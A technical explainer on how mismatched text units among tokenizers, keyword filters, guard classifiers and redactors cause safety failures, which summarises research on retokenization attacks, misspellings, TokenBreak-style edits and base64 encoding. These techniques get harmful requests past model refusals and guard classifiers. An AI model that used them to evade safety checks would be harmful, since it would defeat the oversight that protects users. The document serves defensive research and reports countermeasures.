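# Text unit mismatches between tokenizers, filters and redactors as a source of safety failures

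## Bytes, code points, grapheme clusters and tokens

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually run several other programs around it. A keyword filter looks for listed words or patterns in the user's text. A guard classifier, a separate model, labels the prompt or the reply as safe or unsafe. The main model writes the answer. A redactor finds and masks private or secret data, such as names and card numbers. A log keeps a record for later review. Together these programs form a safety stack.

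Tokenizers, filters and redactors must all divide text into pieces before they can search, count or cut it, but they do not all use the same kind of piece, or text unit. The five units that matter in a safety stack are the byte, the UTF-16 code unit, the code point, the grapheme cluster and the token. The first four give the same count for unaccented English letters, so even extensive testing in English can miss a mismatch between two programs. An accent, an emoji or a word of Hindi is enough to expose it. A filter may then approve text that differs from what the model receives, or a redactor may mask the wrong letters and leave a name visible.

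### Five ways to measure a string

The Unicode standard gives a number, called a code point, to nearly every letter, mark and symbol in use. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal after the prefix U+, so capital A is U+0041 and the thumbs-up sign is U+1F44D.

A code point is a number, and a computer needs a rule for storing it. The most common rule is UTF-8, which *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports is used by 98.5% of websites. UTF-8 writes each code point as one to four bytes. The 128 characters of the older ASCII standard (English letters, digits, common punctuation) take one byte each, é takes two, a Devanagari letter three and most emoji four. UTF-16 uses 16-bit code units, one for a code point up to U+FFFF and two for a higher one. JavaScript, Java and .NET index their strings in these units, so a lone thumbs-up emoji has length 2 in JavaScript.

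A reader sees "g" with two dots above it as one character, but Unicode has no single code point for it and encodes it as two. The Unicode Consortium (2026) therefore publishes rules for finding grapheme clusters, the groups of code points that a reader sees as single characters. A cluster has no maximum size. By default, a program breaks the text between every two code points, but a short list of rules forbids particular breaks. The program must not break before an accent or another combining mark, before a skin-tone modifier, or on either side of the invisible "zero width joiner" (U+200D) where it links two pictures into one emoji.

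A single emoji can have different counts of code points, UTF-16 code units and UTF-8 bytes. A thumbs-up with a medium skin tone consists of two code points, the hand (U+1F44D) and a colour modifier (U+1F3FD). Both lie above U+FFFF, so each takes two code units and four bytes, for a total of four code units and eight bytes. The woman technologist consists of three code points, a woman (U+1F469), a zero width joiner (U+200D) and a laptop (U+1F4BB). The joiner lies below U+FFFF and takes one code unit and three bytes, so the whole emoji takes five code units and 11 bytes.

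| What the reader sees | Grapheme clusters | Code points | UTF-16 code units | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| é, as one code point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| é, as e plus an accent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Thumbs-up with skin tone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Woman technologist | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Counts of grapheme clusters, code points and bytes can also differ in text without emoji. *String length* (Willison, 2019) repeats the example of the name José with a line under every letter, which has 4 grapheme clusters, 9 code points and 14 bytes. In pure ASCII, the counts differ only for the Windows line ending, where two characters, a carriage return and a line feed, form a single grapheme cluster.

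The grapheme cluster is also the least settled of the five units, so two programs that both count clusters can get different totals. The Unicode Consortium defines an extended version of the rules, which it recommends, and an older legacy version, and lets developers adapt either to a language. The Devanagari syllable षि is one extended cluster but two legacy ones.

Evan Hahn's slides on string length in JavaScript show how easily an ordinary product can end up measuring text in two different units. A web form checks in JavaScript that the text is shorter than 20, and the server makes what looks like the same check in Python. JavaScript counts UTF-16 code units, while Python counts code points. A farmer emoji with a skin tone is 7 code units and 4 code points, so a message of three farmers has a length of 21 in the browser, which rejects it, and 12 on the server, which would have accepted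 it.

### How tokenizers cut a word

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model computes with their numeric IDs. Raschka explains that developers usually fit the tokenizer before they train the model and then keep it fixed. The trained model therefore depends on that vocabulary, so an engineer who finds that two models in a stack split text differently cannot simply switch one to the other's tokenizer.

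Most vocabularies contain common words whole and fragments for building rare ones. Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization algorithms* explains the three families of tokenizer that work this way, using one toy corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5.

Byte pair encoding, or BPE, is the most common tokenization method. According to slides from the University of Washington, Sennrich and colleagues introduced it in 2016 and OpenAI's GPT-2 made it popular in 2019. Training starts from single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. In the toy collection, "u" and "g" stand together 20 times, so the first merge produces "ug". The second produces "un", and the third joins "h" and "ug" into "hug". To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" becomes b + ug. No word in the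 collection contains an m, so in Hugging Face's worked example "mug" becomes an "unknown" token followed by ug. "Rug" would produce the same tokens, so a model using this tokenizer could not distinguish the two words.

WordPiece, the method used by BERT and its relatives, also builds pieces up from letters, but it scores a pair by dividing the pair's frequency by the product of its parts' frequencies. This favours pairs whose letters seldom occur apart. On the toy collection, "g" and "s" score 5/(20 × 5) = 0.05, against 0.028 for "u" and "g", so WordPiece first merges "g" and "s", which BPE would have merged later. To split a word, WordPiece ignores the order of the merges and repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary piece that fits at the start of the remaining text. It splits "hugs" into "hug" + "s". Hugging Face points out that BPE's procedure, applied to the same learned merges, would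 have given "hu" + "gs". The same vocabulary can therefore yield different tokens for the same word, depending on the splitting rule.

Unigram, the method used by T5 and several other models, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful until the vocabulary is the right size. Each remaining piece has a probability, and the tokenizer chooses the split whose pieces' probabilities have the highest product. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* uses the example "unhug". Out of 210 occurrences of all pieces, "un" accounts for 16 and "hug" for 15, so the split un + hug scores (16/210) × (15/210), about 0.0054. The tokenizer chooses it over un + h + ug, which scores about 0.0005. The lower-scoring split is still valid, and developers can make a Unigram tokenizer sample such alternatives during training. Writing the same string with a different valid sequence of tokens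 is called retokenization, the subject of the next section.

Tokens also differ from the other units in how they behave when text is joined. Joining two token sequences and decoding the result always gives the same text as decoding each sequence and joining afterwards. But for a tokenizer τ and strings x and y, τ(xy) need not equal τ(x)τ(y). With the toy BPE merges, "h" and "ug" give two tokens when tokenized separately but the single token "hug" when joined first. Firestone and colleagues prove this for tokenizers in general. A program that tokenizes part of a message can therefore get tokens that don't occur when another program tokenizes the whole message.

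### Byte-level vocabularies

The standard solution to the "mug" problem is to start the vocabulary with the 256 possible values of a byte and use BPE to merge bytes. Starting with every Unicode character would make the vocabulary enormous. Every string can be represented as bytes, so a byte-level tokenizer never needs an "unknown" token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, consisting of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one token that marks the end of a text.

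A token may end in the middle of a character, depending on the script and the vocabulary. The *Rigveda* opens with the Devanagari letter अ, which UTF-8 stores as the three bytes E0 A4 85. In an OpenAI vocabulary that Firestone and colleagues examined, the first two bytes form one token and the last byte another. A Serbian sample tokenized with the vocabulary of Qwen3, a Chinese model, had no such splits.

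Some developers use a compromise, the byte-fallback vocabulary, in which ordinary tokens contain only whole characters and single-byte tokens represent anything rare. Firestone and colleagues classify Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma as byte-fallback, and OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 3 as byte-level. Llama's developers changed approach with Llama 3, so a program written for Llama 2's tokens could encounter broken characters in ordinary Hindi for the first time after moving to Llama 3. Byte fallback makes broken characters rarer but still possible. A model can produce invalid UTF-8 if its vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself, and the single-byte tokens include such tokens.

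Firestone and colleagues also measured what happens when a program that processes a model's output assumes that tokens contain only whole characters. They tested SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a formal grammar. Version 0.2.0 checked the output character by character, but the model's tokens could end partway through a character. On 100 tasks that called for a single emoji, it crashed every time. After the researchers rebuilt the check to work on bytes, version 0.3.0 never crashed and gave the right emoji in 62% of cases. SynCode is not a safety filter, but a filter that made the same assumption might process damaged text without crashing, which would be harder to notice.

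### Normalization

Some characters have more than one spelling in Unicode. The letter é can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining acute accent, U+0301. The two look the same on screen, but a program that compares bytes or code points treats them as different, so a search for "café" in one spelling misses it in the other. Normalization rewrites text so that equivalent spellings become identical, and the Unicode Consortium generally advises that programs treat such spellings as equal. The consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four standard forms, all of which first split composite characters and sort the accents into a fixed order. NFD and NFKD stop there, while NFC and NFKC recombine the composites, so é ends as two code points in NFD and one in NFC. NFKC and NFKD also erase differences of style, for instance by turning a superscript 5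 into an ordinary one, and the consortium warns against applying them blindly because such differences can carry meaning. Normalization can also change a string's length, so a position measured beforehand may point to a different letter afterwards.

### One message through the stack

Suppose a user sends "Thanks 👍🏽 Call José on Monday", with é as a single code point. The message is 28 grapheme clusters, 29 code points, 31 UTF-16 code units or 36 UTF-8 bytes long.

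A keyword filter's unit usually depends on the programming language it is written in. In *Dealing with unicode character counts*, a discussion about Rust's regular-expression library, a programmer searched the string "hello 🌎" with Rust and with Python. Both matched the whole string, but Rust reported that the match ended at position 10 and Python at position 7. A reply attributes the difference to how each language represents strings. Rust stores them as UTF-8, so a program can use a byte position to jump to the right place without counting from the start. Python treats a string as a sequence of code points, so a code-point position serves the same purpose. Java and C# report UTF-16 code units, which would put the end of this match at 8. Each number is correct in its own language, but problems start when one program passes a position to another without its unit.

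Next the guard classifier reads the message. It is usually a language model, so it reads the message as tokens from its own vocabulary. The main model then reads the same message as tokens from a different vocabulary, unless the developers built both models on the same base. Each model's input limit is also a number of tokens, and the same message may fit one limit and exceed the other.

The redactor often handles two units at once. If it uses a model to recognise names, the model labels tokens, and other code converts the labels into a span, a stretch of text defined by start and end positions called offsets. The unit of those offsets varies between products. Microsoft's *Multilingual and emoji support in Language service features* describes a text-analysis service that counts grapheme clusters unless the customer chooses another unit. In the example message, the name José starts at offset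 14 in grapheme clusters, 15 in code points, 17 in UTF-16 code units and 21 in bytes. Finally, the log stores the message as bytes, and if the log has a size limit in bytes, truncation can split an emoji.

If the redactor reports the position of José in code points, from 15 to 19, and a JavaScript program does the masking, the program treats those offsets as UTF-16 code units. It masks the last "l" of "Call", the space and the letters "Jo", but leaves "sé" visible. The redactor found the name and the masking code applied the offsets it received, yet half of a private name still reached the log. The thumbs-up emoji in the text was enough to cause the leak, without any attack.

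### The general form of the failure

In all these cases, one program checks one representation of the text, and another program acts on a different one. Whether the first program's guarantee still holds for the second representation depends on the conversion between them. Often no one has examined that conversion, because it happens inside a library or belongs to another team.

The pattern is older than language models. In *Unicode Security Considerations*, the Unicode Consortium describes a "gatekeeper" that inspects incoming text and lets only safe text through to components that trust it. If the gatekeeper looks for the word "delete" and a later step converts text to lowercase, "DELETE" passes the check and then becomes the forbidden word. Early UTF-8 software had a similar problem with bytes. It accepted encodings that were longer than necessary, so a backslash, normally one byte, could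 also arrive as two. A gatekeeper that searched for the usual byte missed the longer form, and the next program converted it to UTF-16 and produced a real backslash, which can give access to other directories. The consortium closed this gap by forbidding software to interpret the longer encodings. It has not maintained the report since 2014 and cautions in its *Stabilized Technical Report* notice that some of the recommendations may conflict with newer standards, but the description of the gatekeeper problem applies equally well to guard classifiers and web servers.

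A mismatch can also make a system too strict. The same report gives a hypothetical example in which a user registry stores names as typed, but the access control system normalizes them first. A legitimate user whose name changes under normalization is denied access. More seriously, a new user whose name normalizes to someone else's gets that person's access. Engineers are more likely to hear about the wrongful denials, because the affected users complain.

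The order of processing steps matters as much as the choice of unit. The essay *Is Unicode Safe?* describes a program that neutralises special characters in user input before writing it to a database, then converts wide East Asian versions of characters to their ordinary forms. The conversion can create special characters after the only check for them has run. Swapping the two steps fixes the problem, but in a many-layered stack the programmer who wrote the check may not know that the conversion exists.

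People also use encodings such as base64 to get text past filters, but these pose a different problem. Base64 writes any data in a small set of plain characters, so "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". Every program in the stack receives the same eight ASCII characters in the same positions, and whatever tokens a model uses, they spell the same string. A capable model can work out that the string means "hello", but a keyword filter does not decode it. *Is Unicode Safe?* mentions a similar problem in network security from 2007, when Cisco devices that inspected web traffic could fail to decode certain encoded addresses and so miss harmful ones. Converting offsets or normalizing the text would not help in such cases. The filter has to decode the content before checking it, or the stack needs a guard that can interpret the encoding as well as the main model can.

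## One string, several token sequences

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows many token sequences for the same string, but the tokenizer produces only one, and a language model learns from that one. If the model later receives the text as a different sequence, it can usually still understand a request, but it may fail to refuse a harmful one. The bytes, code points and grapheme clusters are identical, so a check that works in any of those units cannot detect the difference. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured how much this weakens refusals, found part of the cause inside the model and trained models to resist it.

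### Canonical tokenization and depth

The token sequence that a tokenizer normally produces for a string is its canonical tokenization, and any other sequence that decodes to the same string is non-canonical. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" + "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so "peng" + "uin" is a non-canonical tokenization of the same word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, *Adversarial Tokenization*, 2025).

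The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so developers cannot train or test a model on all of them. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokenizer encodes "revolution" as one token. Without that token, each of the three fragments can appear whole or as separate letters, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 more sequences, or nine in all. Ten words with nine tokenizations each have 9¹⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion.

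Wolf and colleagues measure how far a sequence t departs from the canonical one, t_c, by its depth, the number of tokens it adds: d(t) = |t| − |t_c|. In the toy example, re + v + ol + ution has depth 3 and the ten separate letters have depth 9. Because depth measures only how finely a sequence splits the text, a non-canonical sequence can have depth 0, as in the "penguin" example above, where both token sequences have two tokens.

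### How models read unfamiliar sequences

Instruction-tuned models cope fairly well with token sequences they have never seen. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three such models randomly retokenized questions from 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. With every word split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. An unusual tokenization sometimes helped. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right instead of from the left.

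The models seem to treat retokenized text as misspelled. Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 92% of retokenized words. But when shown a misspelled word beside a correctly spelled, retokenized one and asked which contained the mistake, it chose correctly only 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing.

Part of this tolerance develops before any instruction training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested whether OLMo-2-7B recognises a passage after reading a retokenized copy of it. The copy reduced the model's surprise at the passage from about 2.5 nats per token to about 0.06 (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). The researchers also found that the model's internal states for different tokenizations of a prompt grow closer during training but never quite coincide.

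Changing how a request is tokenized can disrupt a model's refusals more than its understanding. Geh and colleagues found that a safety-trained model can become less likely to refuse a harmful request when only the tokenization changes and the text stays the same. They attribute this to the difference in the amount of training data. Pre-training uses so much text that the model's understanding of words carries over to many tokenizations. Safety training comes later and uses comparatively little data, nearly all of it in the canonical tokenization, so refusals may not carry over as far.

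### Who controls the tokens

Someone who can only send text to a service cannot choose a non-canonical tokenization, because the service runs the tokenizer. Choosing one requires control of the token IDs, which people have when they run an open-weight model on their own computer or use an API that accepts token IDs as well as strings.

A service can prevent this attack by accepting only strings, or by decoding every incoming sequence to text and tokenizing it again. Geh and colleagues note that the first measure removes the token-level access some customers need for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. The second may not return the IDs the customer sent, since two different IDs in Gemma 2's vocabulary both stand for the letter q. Neither measure protects a model whose weights are public.

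If the service accepts token IDs but gives its guard classifier the decoded text, the guard will tokenize that text canonically and may check a different sequence from the one the main model processes. Even if both receive the same IDs, the guard may miss more harmful requests when the tokenization is noncanonical. Geh and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a guard classifier that shares Llama 3's tokenizer, on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It missed 3.3% of the requests in canonical form and 16.2% in the tokenizations that had weakened Llama 3's refusals.

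Non-canonical sequences can also arise by accident, when a program tokenizes parts of a prompt separately and then joins them. Suppose a template ends with "My pet is a ", including the final space, and the program appends "cat". Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the canonical sequence has a single token for " cat". The assembled prompt instead has one token for the space and another for "cat". Zheng and colleagues describe the related prompt boundary problem, in which a prompt stops partway through what would normally be one token and the model underestimates the probability of the rest. Leading models still have this problem. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 tried to reduce it by randomly splitting some punctuation tokens during training.

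An accidental seam adds only a token or so. To measure the effect of a change that small, Wolf and colleagues tried all 526 ways of splitting one token in two across 20 sentences, and recorded how each split altered the probability that OLMo-2-7B gave to a fixed continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about 10%, and 39% of splits raised it. A few had large effects, such as splitting "river" into "riv" + "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Longer series of splits made the continuation harder to predict in every sentence tested, but the rate varied greatly between sentences, so the number of splits alone is a poor guide to the damage.

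Most accidental seams are therefore probably harmless, though a few may not be. The experiment measured prediction in a base model, which had no instruction or safety training. None of these studies tested whether an ordinary seam can weaken a refusal. Engineers can avoid seams by joining the text first and tokenizing it once.

### Retokenizing the reply or the prompt

An obvious remedy is to train the model on many tokenizations. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on randomly split tokens and tested it on word games that depend on spelling. Random splits cut the accuracy of a conventionally trained version by 29.8%, while that of the fine-tuned models stayed nearly constant. The tests did not measure refusals.

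Wolf and colleagues prove that it matters which half of a training example the developer retokenizes. Their first proposition concerns the text that the model must predict. Let X be a string, let q(·|X) be the distribution from which the developer draws its tokenization T, and let P be the model's probabilities. The average training loss is then

E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(·|X))] + E[KL(q(·|X) ‖ P(·|X))].

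The first term on the right is the loss from predicting the text itself. The second is the entropy of the tokenizer, or how unpredictably it splits a given string. The third, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the different tokenizations are from those the developer used. Training can reduce the third term to zero but cannot change the second. An ordinary tokenizer always splits a string the same way, so its entropy is zero. If a developer picks one of the nine tokenizations of "revolution" at random, even a perfect model can only give each a probability of 1/9, which adds log 9, about 2.2 nats, to its loss on the word.

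A model that reaches this optimum has also learned to write in randomly split tokens. Wolf and colleagues confirmed this with StochasTok, an existing method that splits tokens at random in both prompts and replies. At its three heaviest settings, between 42% and 92% of the tokens in the model's own output were non-canonical. The heaviest setting made refusals much more robust. But a filter that matches listed words by token ID would miss many of them in such output, so the fix would create a new mismatch between the model and the filter.

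The second proposition covers the case in which the developer retokenizes the prompt Z and leaves the reply X canonical. Writing t_Z for the retokenized prompt and μ for the true distribution of replies, the loss is

E[−log P(t_c(X) | t_Z)] = H(X|Z) + E[KL(μ(·|Z) ‖ P(·|t_Z))] + E[−log P(t_c(X) | X, t_Z)].

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the reply that remains once the prompt is known. The second term is zero when the model gives every reply its true probability, and the third is zero when the model always writes the reply canonically. The minimum is therefore H(X|Z), as in ordinary training. The tokenizer's entropy does not appear because the random split depends only on the prompt's text and adds no information about the right reply. For example, a question about penguins has the same answer whether the word is split as p + enguin or peng + uin.

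This result applies to the best possible model with unlimited data, so it does not guarantee that a short fine-tuning run will leave a real model's other abilities intact.

### Training for consistency

Wolf and colleagues build their training method on the second proposition. They make two copies of a model, a frozen reference and a student. The reference reads a prompt in canonical form and writes a reply of up to 128 tokens. The student reads a retokenized version of the prompt, followed by the same reply. At each position j in the reply y, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and adds up the divergences:

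D(t_c, t) = Σ_j KL(P_ref(· | t_c, y_<j) ‖ P_student(· | t, y_<j)).

The method trains the student to behave on a retokenized prompt as the original model behaves on the canonical one, so it needs neither human labels nor model answers. For each prompt, the researchers drew eight random tokenizations, averaging 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical version. They trained on the two with the largest divergence, and on the canonical prompt to preserve the student's normal behaviour. Using only these two instead of all eight made no detectable difference to robustness and cut the backward passes per prompt from nine to three.

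A variant called representation matching compares the two copies' internal activations at the last token of the prompt, instead of their output probabilities.

The main experiments used OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 28% of the training prompts were harmful requests from AdvBench, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The researchers tested each trained model on 200 other AdvBench requests, in tokenizations chosen to defeat that model. Attack success is the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe. The table also shows how often each model refused harmless prompts that look dangerous, and how its score changed on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The original model scored 0.682 on IFEval.

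| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success | Refusal of safe prompts | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.065 | – |
| Model's own replies, canonical prompts only | 0.325 | 0.102 | −0.067 |
| StochasTok (light setting), prompts and replies | 0.205 | 0.108 | −0.176 |
| Supervised replies, retokenized prompts | 0.020 | 0.235 | −0.185 |
| Consistency, KL | 0.020 | 0.068 | −0.046 |
| Consistency, representation matching | 0.038 | 0.064 | −0.124 |
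| Consistency, KL, benign prompts only | 0.315 | 0.045 | not reported |

The KL objective cut attack success from 0.400 to 0.020 and barely changed refusals of safe prompts. Ordinary supervised training on retokenized prompts gave the same protection, but the model's IFEval score dropped four times as much. The supervised model's high refusal rate for safe prompts is less certain, since two more runs with different random seeds gave 0.092 and 0.110.

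The last row shows that training on benign prompts alone reduced attack success only to 0.315. The original model already refuses harmful requests in canonical form, and harmful prompts train the student to extend these refusals to other tokenizations. However, a model trained only on harmful prompts refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

Deep retokenization mattered too. When the training sequences were only 1.28 times the canonical length, the KL objective left attack success at 0.165. Extra tokenizations could not replace extra prompts. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, training on an eighth of the prompts, with additional retokenizations to keep the number of examples the same, gave an attack success of 0.206 on randomly sampled replies. The full set of prompts gave 0.022, and an eighth of the prompts without the additional retokenizations gave 0.060.

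The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the classifier and on small details of the prompt text. A second classifier, from the HarmBench project, gave lower rates than Llama Guard throughout. For the model trained on its own replies to canonical prompts, the rate was 0.130 with the HarmBench classifier and 0.325 with Llama Guard. With either classifier, consistency training removed nearly all of the successes. In an earlier version of the study, the evaluation code left a newline out of the template around each message and omitted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Attack success on the original model was 0.565 in that version and 0.400 after the correction.

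### The refusal signal inside the model

Wolf and colleagues also looked for the point at which the refusal fails. They applied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, at the last token of the prompt. They trained one probe to tell harmful prompts from benign ones and another to sort harmful prompts into six topics. They fitted both on canonical prompts and then left them unchanged.

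The refusal probe correctly classified all 63 new harmful prompts in canonical form. Its accuracy fell to 0.603 on random retokenizations and to 0.317 on attacked prompts of the same depth, where it classified about two-thirds of the requests as benign. The topic probe's accuracy fell from 0.762 on canonical prompts to 0.571 on random retokenizations, but was no lower under attack, at 0.587. Always guessing the most common topic would have scored 0.35. Any deep retokenization therefore weakens both signals, and the attack weakens the refusal signal further but not the topic signal. Unsafe replies became more common as the refusal probe's accuracy fell, rising from none on canonical prompts to 22.8% on random retokenizations with 21 to 40 added tokens and 40.0% under attack.

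A low probe score does not prove that the missing signal causes the unsafe reply, so the researchers tested this by restoring the signal. They computed the average difference between the model's activations for harmful and benign prompts, then added it while the model answered 80 prompts on which the attack had previously succeeded. The model refused 78.7% of them, and 5.0% of the replies were unsafe. When the researchers added a random vector of the same size instead, 92.5% were unsafe. The model can still refuse under attack, but the retokenized prompt does not trigger the refusal. Adding the signal is too crude to use as a defence because, in an earlier run, it made the model refuse 55% of benign prompts.

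Consistency training with the KL objective raised the original probe's accuracy under attack to 0.921, and representation matching raised it to 0.984. Training on benign prompts alone left it at 0.333, even though that training removed about three-quarters of the distance between the model's final-layer activations for retokenized and canonical harmful prompts. Someone who measured only that distance would have judged the model largely repaired.

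### Spelling mistakes

If models treat unfamiliar tokenizations like misspelled text, real misspellings might also weaken refusals. Wolf and colleagues randomly substituted characters in the 200 harmful requests and tokenized the results normally. The original OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe replies to the unaltered requests, but 19.5% of its replies to the misspelled ones were unsafe.

Spelling mistakes may matter more than the attack on token IDs for a company that runs a safety stack, because anyone who can type can make them, and neither accepting only strings nor re-encoding the input removes them. Guard classifiers can also make errors when someone alters the words they depend on.

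Consistency training also worked on misspelled prompts, although the training data contained none. The share of unsafe responses was zero for the KL model and 1.0% for the representation-matching model. The model trained only on benign prompts did worse than the original, at 26.5%. The trained models refused misspelled ordinary instructions as often as before, so they were not simply refusing everything misspelled, but their refusal rate for misspelled versions of the safe but dangerous-looking prompts rose by about six percentage points.

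### What the training costs

Every fine-tuned model lost some general ability. With the KL objective, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell by 0.039 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.033 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two smaller models lost more. On IFEval, Llama-3.2-3B fell by 0.216 and Gemma-3-4B by 0.227, nearly a third of their original scores. Representation matching caused larger losses on some tests, lowering Llama's score by 0.293 on MMLU and Gemma's by 0.541 on GSM8K. The KL objective also raised Llama's refusal rate on safe prompts from 0.060 to 0.190.

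Protection against retokenization did not reliably extend to other attacks. Results against BEAST, an established attack that appends text to a request, depended on the training objective.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Consistency, KL | Representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.410 | 0.225 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.465 | 0.735 | 0.245 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.655 | 0.816 | 0.455 |

The KL objective, the more successful of the two on OLMo's benchmarks, made two of the three models easier to attack in this way. Representation matching lowered the attack's success rate on all three, but the drop for Gemma overstates the improvement, because 41% of its replies were degenerate (for example, a single word repeated over and over) and the researchers did not count these as successful attacks. Results for a third attack, which edits characters in the request, were also mixed. A developer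 who adopts consistency training would have to repeat all safety tests afterwards, including those unrelated to tokens.

### Larger models and other languages

The refusal experiments cover small open models. The largest model Wolf and colleagues tested was OLMo-2-7B. They ran the probes on that model alone and used a single training run for many of their comparisons. Geh and colleagues used models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families.

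The evidence on larger models is about ability. Jain and colleagues gave models retokenized versions of 164 programming problems. Larger OLMo-2 models solved more of them than smaller ones, and stronger models generally stayed stronger. But the loss from retokenization varied by family. It was very small for Qwen3-8B and much larger for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so size does not eliminate the problem.

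These results do not show whether a larger model would refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar tokenizations. Its refusals may extend to them along with its other skills, or it may only become better at understanding and carrying out requests that it fails to recognise as harmful. OLMo-2-7B could understand requests in such tokenizations without reliably refusing the harmful ones, and only a direct test would show whether the same is true of a larger model.

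Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) report in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that earlier work had demonstrated the effect of non-canonical tokenization on safety only for English, and that its effect on ability varies a great deal between languages, models and tasks. They link the variation partly to how finely a tokenizer splits text in each language. In Chinese, the one model that Zheng and colleagues tested, Qwen-2.5-7B, lost only two to four percentage points when it received the text character by character.

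## Guard classifiers with a different tokenizer from the model

A user who can only type text can't set token IDs directly, but changing one letter can produce quite different tokens. A guard classifier and a main model usually have different tokenizers, so the same edit can disrupt one more than the other. The guard may fail to recognize the word its classification depended on, while the main model still interprets the text as the user intended.

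Guards are often small, with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, because they have to check every message without using much compute. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning an existing model such as BERT, which comes with its own tokenizer. The choice of base model therefore determines how the guard splits words, even if the developers didn't consider tokenization when they chose it.

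### One extra letter

TechRadar's *This cyberattack lets hackers crack AI models* gives the harmless example of a spam filter that has learned to block messages containing "lottery" but may let through "You've won the slottery!" If a guard's vocabulary contains "lottery", "slot", "tery" and all the single letters, its tokenizer could split "slottery" into either "s" and "lottery" or "slot" and "tery", depending on how it chooses tokens.

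A WordPiece tokenizer splits "slottery" by taking the longest piece that fits at the start, "slot", which leaves "tery". A BPE tokenizer that learned to merge "s" and "l" before the merges that build "lottery" joins the "l" to the "s", so "lottery" cannot form. A Unigram tokenizer multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible split and picks the split with the highest product. Suppose "s" makes up 1 in 100 pieces, "lottery" 1 in 50,000, "slot" 1 in 40,000 and "tery" 1 in a million. Then s + lottery scores 1 in 5 million and slot + tery scores 1 in 40 billion, so the tokenizer keeps "lottery" whole. If "tery" were a very common piece, the tokenizer could choose slot + tery instead.

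During training, the classifier learned to associate the token "lottery" strongly with spam. It did not learn this association for "slot", which also occurs in messages about appointments, or for "tery", which occurs in "battery" and "artery". The classifier may therefore score a message as harmless if it contains these two tokens instead of "lottery".

The main model may also receive the word in odd pieces, but it has trained on far more text than the guard classifier, including misspellings. The rest of the sentence is about somebody winning something, so the model can recover the word from context, as a human reader does.

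### The TokenBreak tests

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), in *TokenBreak*, measured how often small edits to words mislead classifiers that detect spam, toxic language and prompt injection (text meant to override a developer's instructions to a model). Classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenizers wrongly passed some of the edited texts, while those with Unigram tokenizers passed none.

*The TokenBreak Attack*, by three researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, reports that the targets, whether language models or people, still understood the edited text and responded as they had to the original. It recommends choosing a guard with a Unigram tokenizer. Models in the same family usually use the same type of tokenizer, so a team can often tell from a guard's base model whether the guard is at risk.

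Schulz and colleagues tested a defense for teams that cannot replace their classifier. A Unigram tokenizer splits the message first, and the classifier works from those pieces, so it can again receive "lottery" as a separate token. This cut the average success rate of the edits from 33.09% to 12.63%, but some edited spam and toxic text still got through.

The pass adds little computing time, since tokenizers are fast compared with models. But it can also change how ordinary words are split when they reach the classifier, which learned from its own tokenizer's splits. A developer who adds the pass would need to measure false alarms again, as well as missed attacks.

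### Prompt Guard 2 and the limits of Unigram

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available guard from Meta, already had a Unigram tokenizer when HiddenLayer gave its advice. It is a pair of small classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that label prompts as benign or malicious. According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, Meta modified the tokenizer to resist attacks that fragment tokens or insert whitespace.

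In Meta's private English test, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks, while the larger new model caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%, all at a threshold where 1% of benign prompts raised a false alarm. Meta credits the gain to a new training objective and gives no separate result for the tokenizer. It also warns in the card that attackers may develop ways around the guard.

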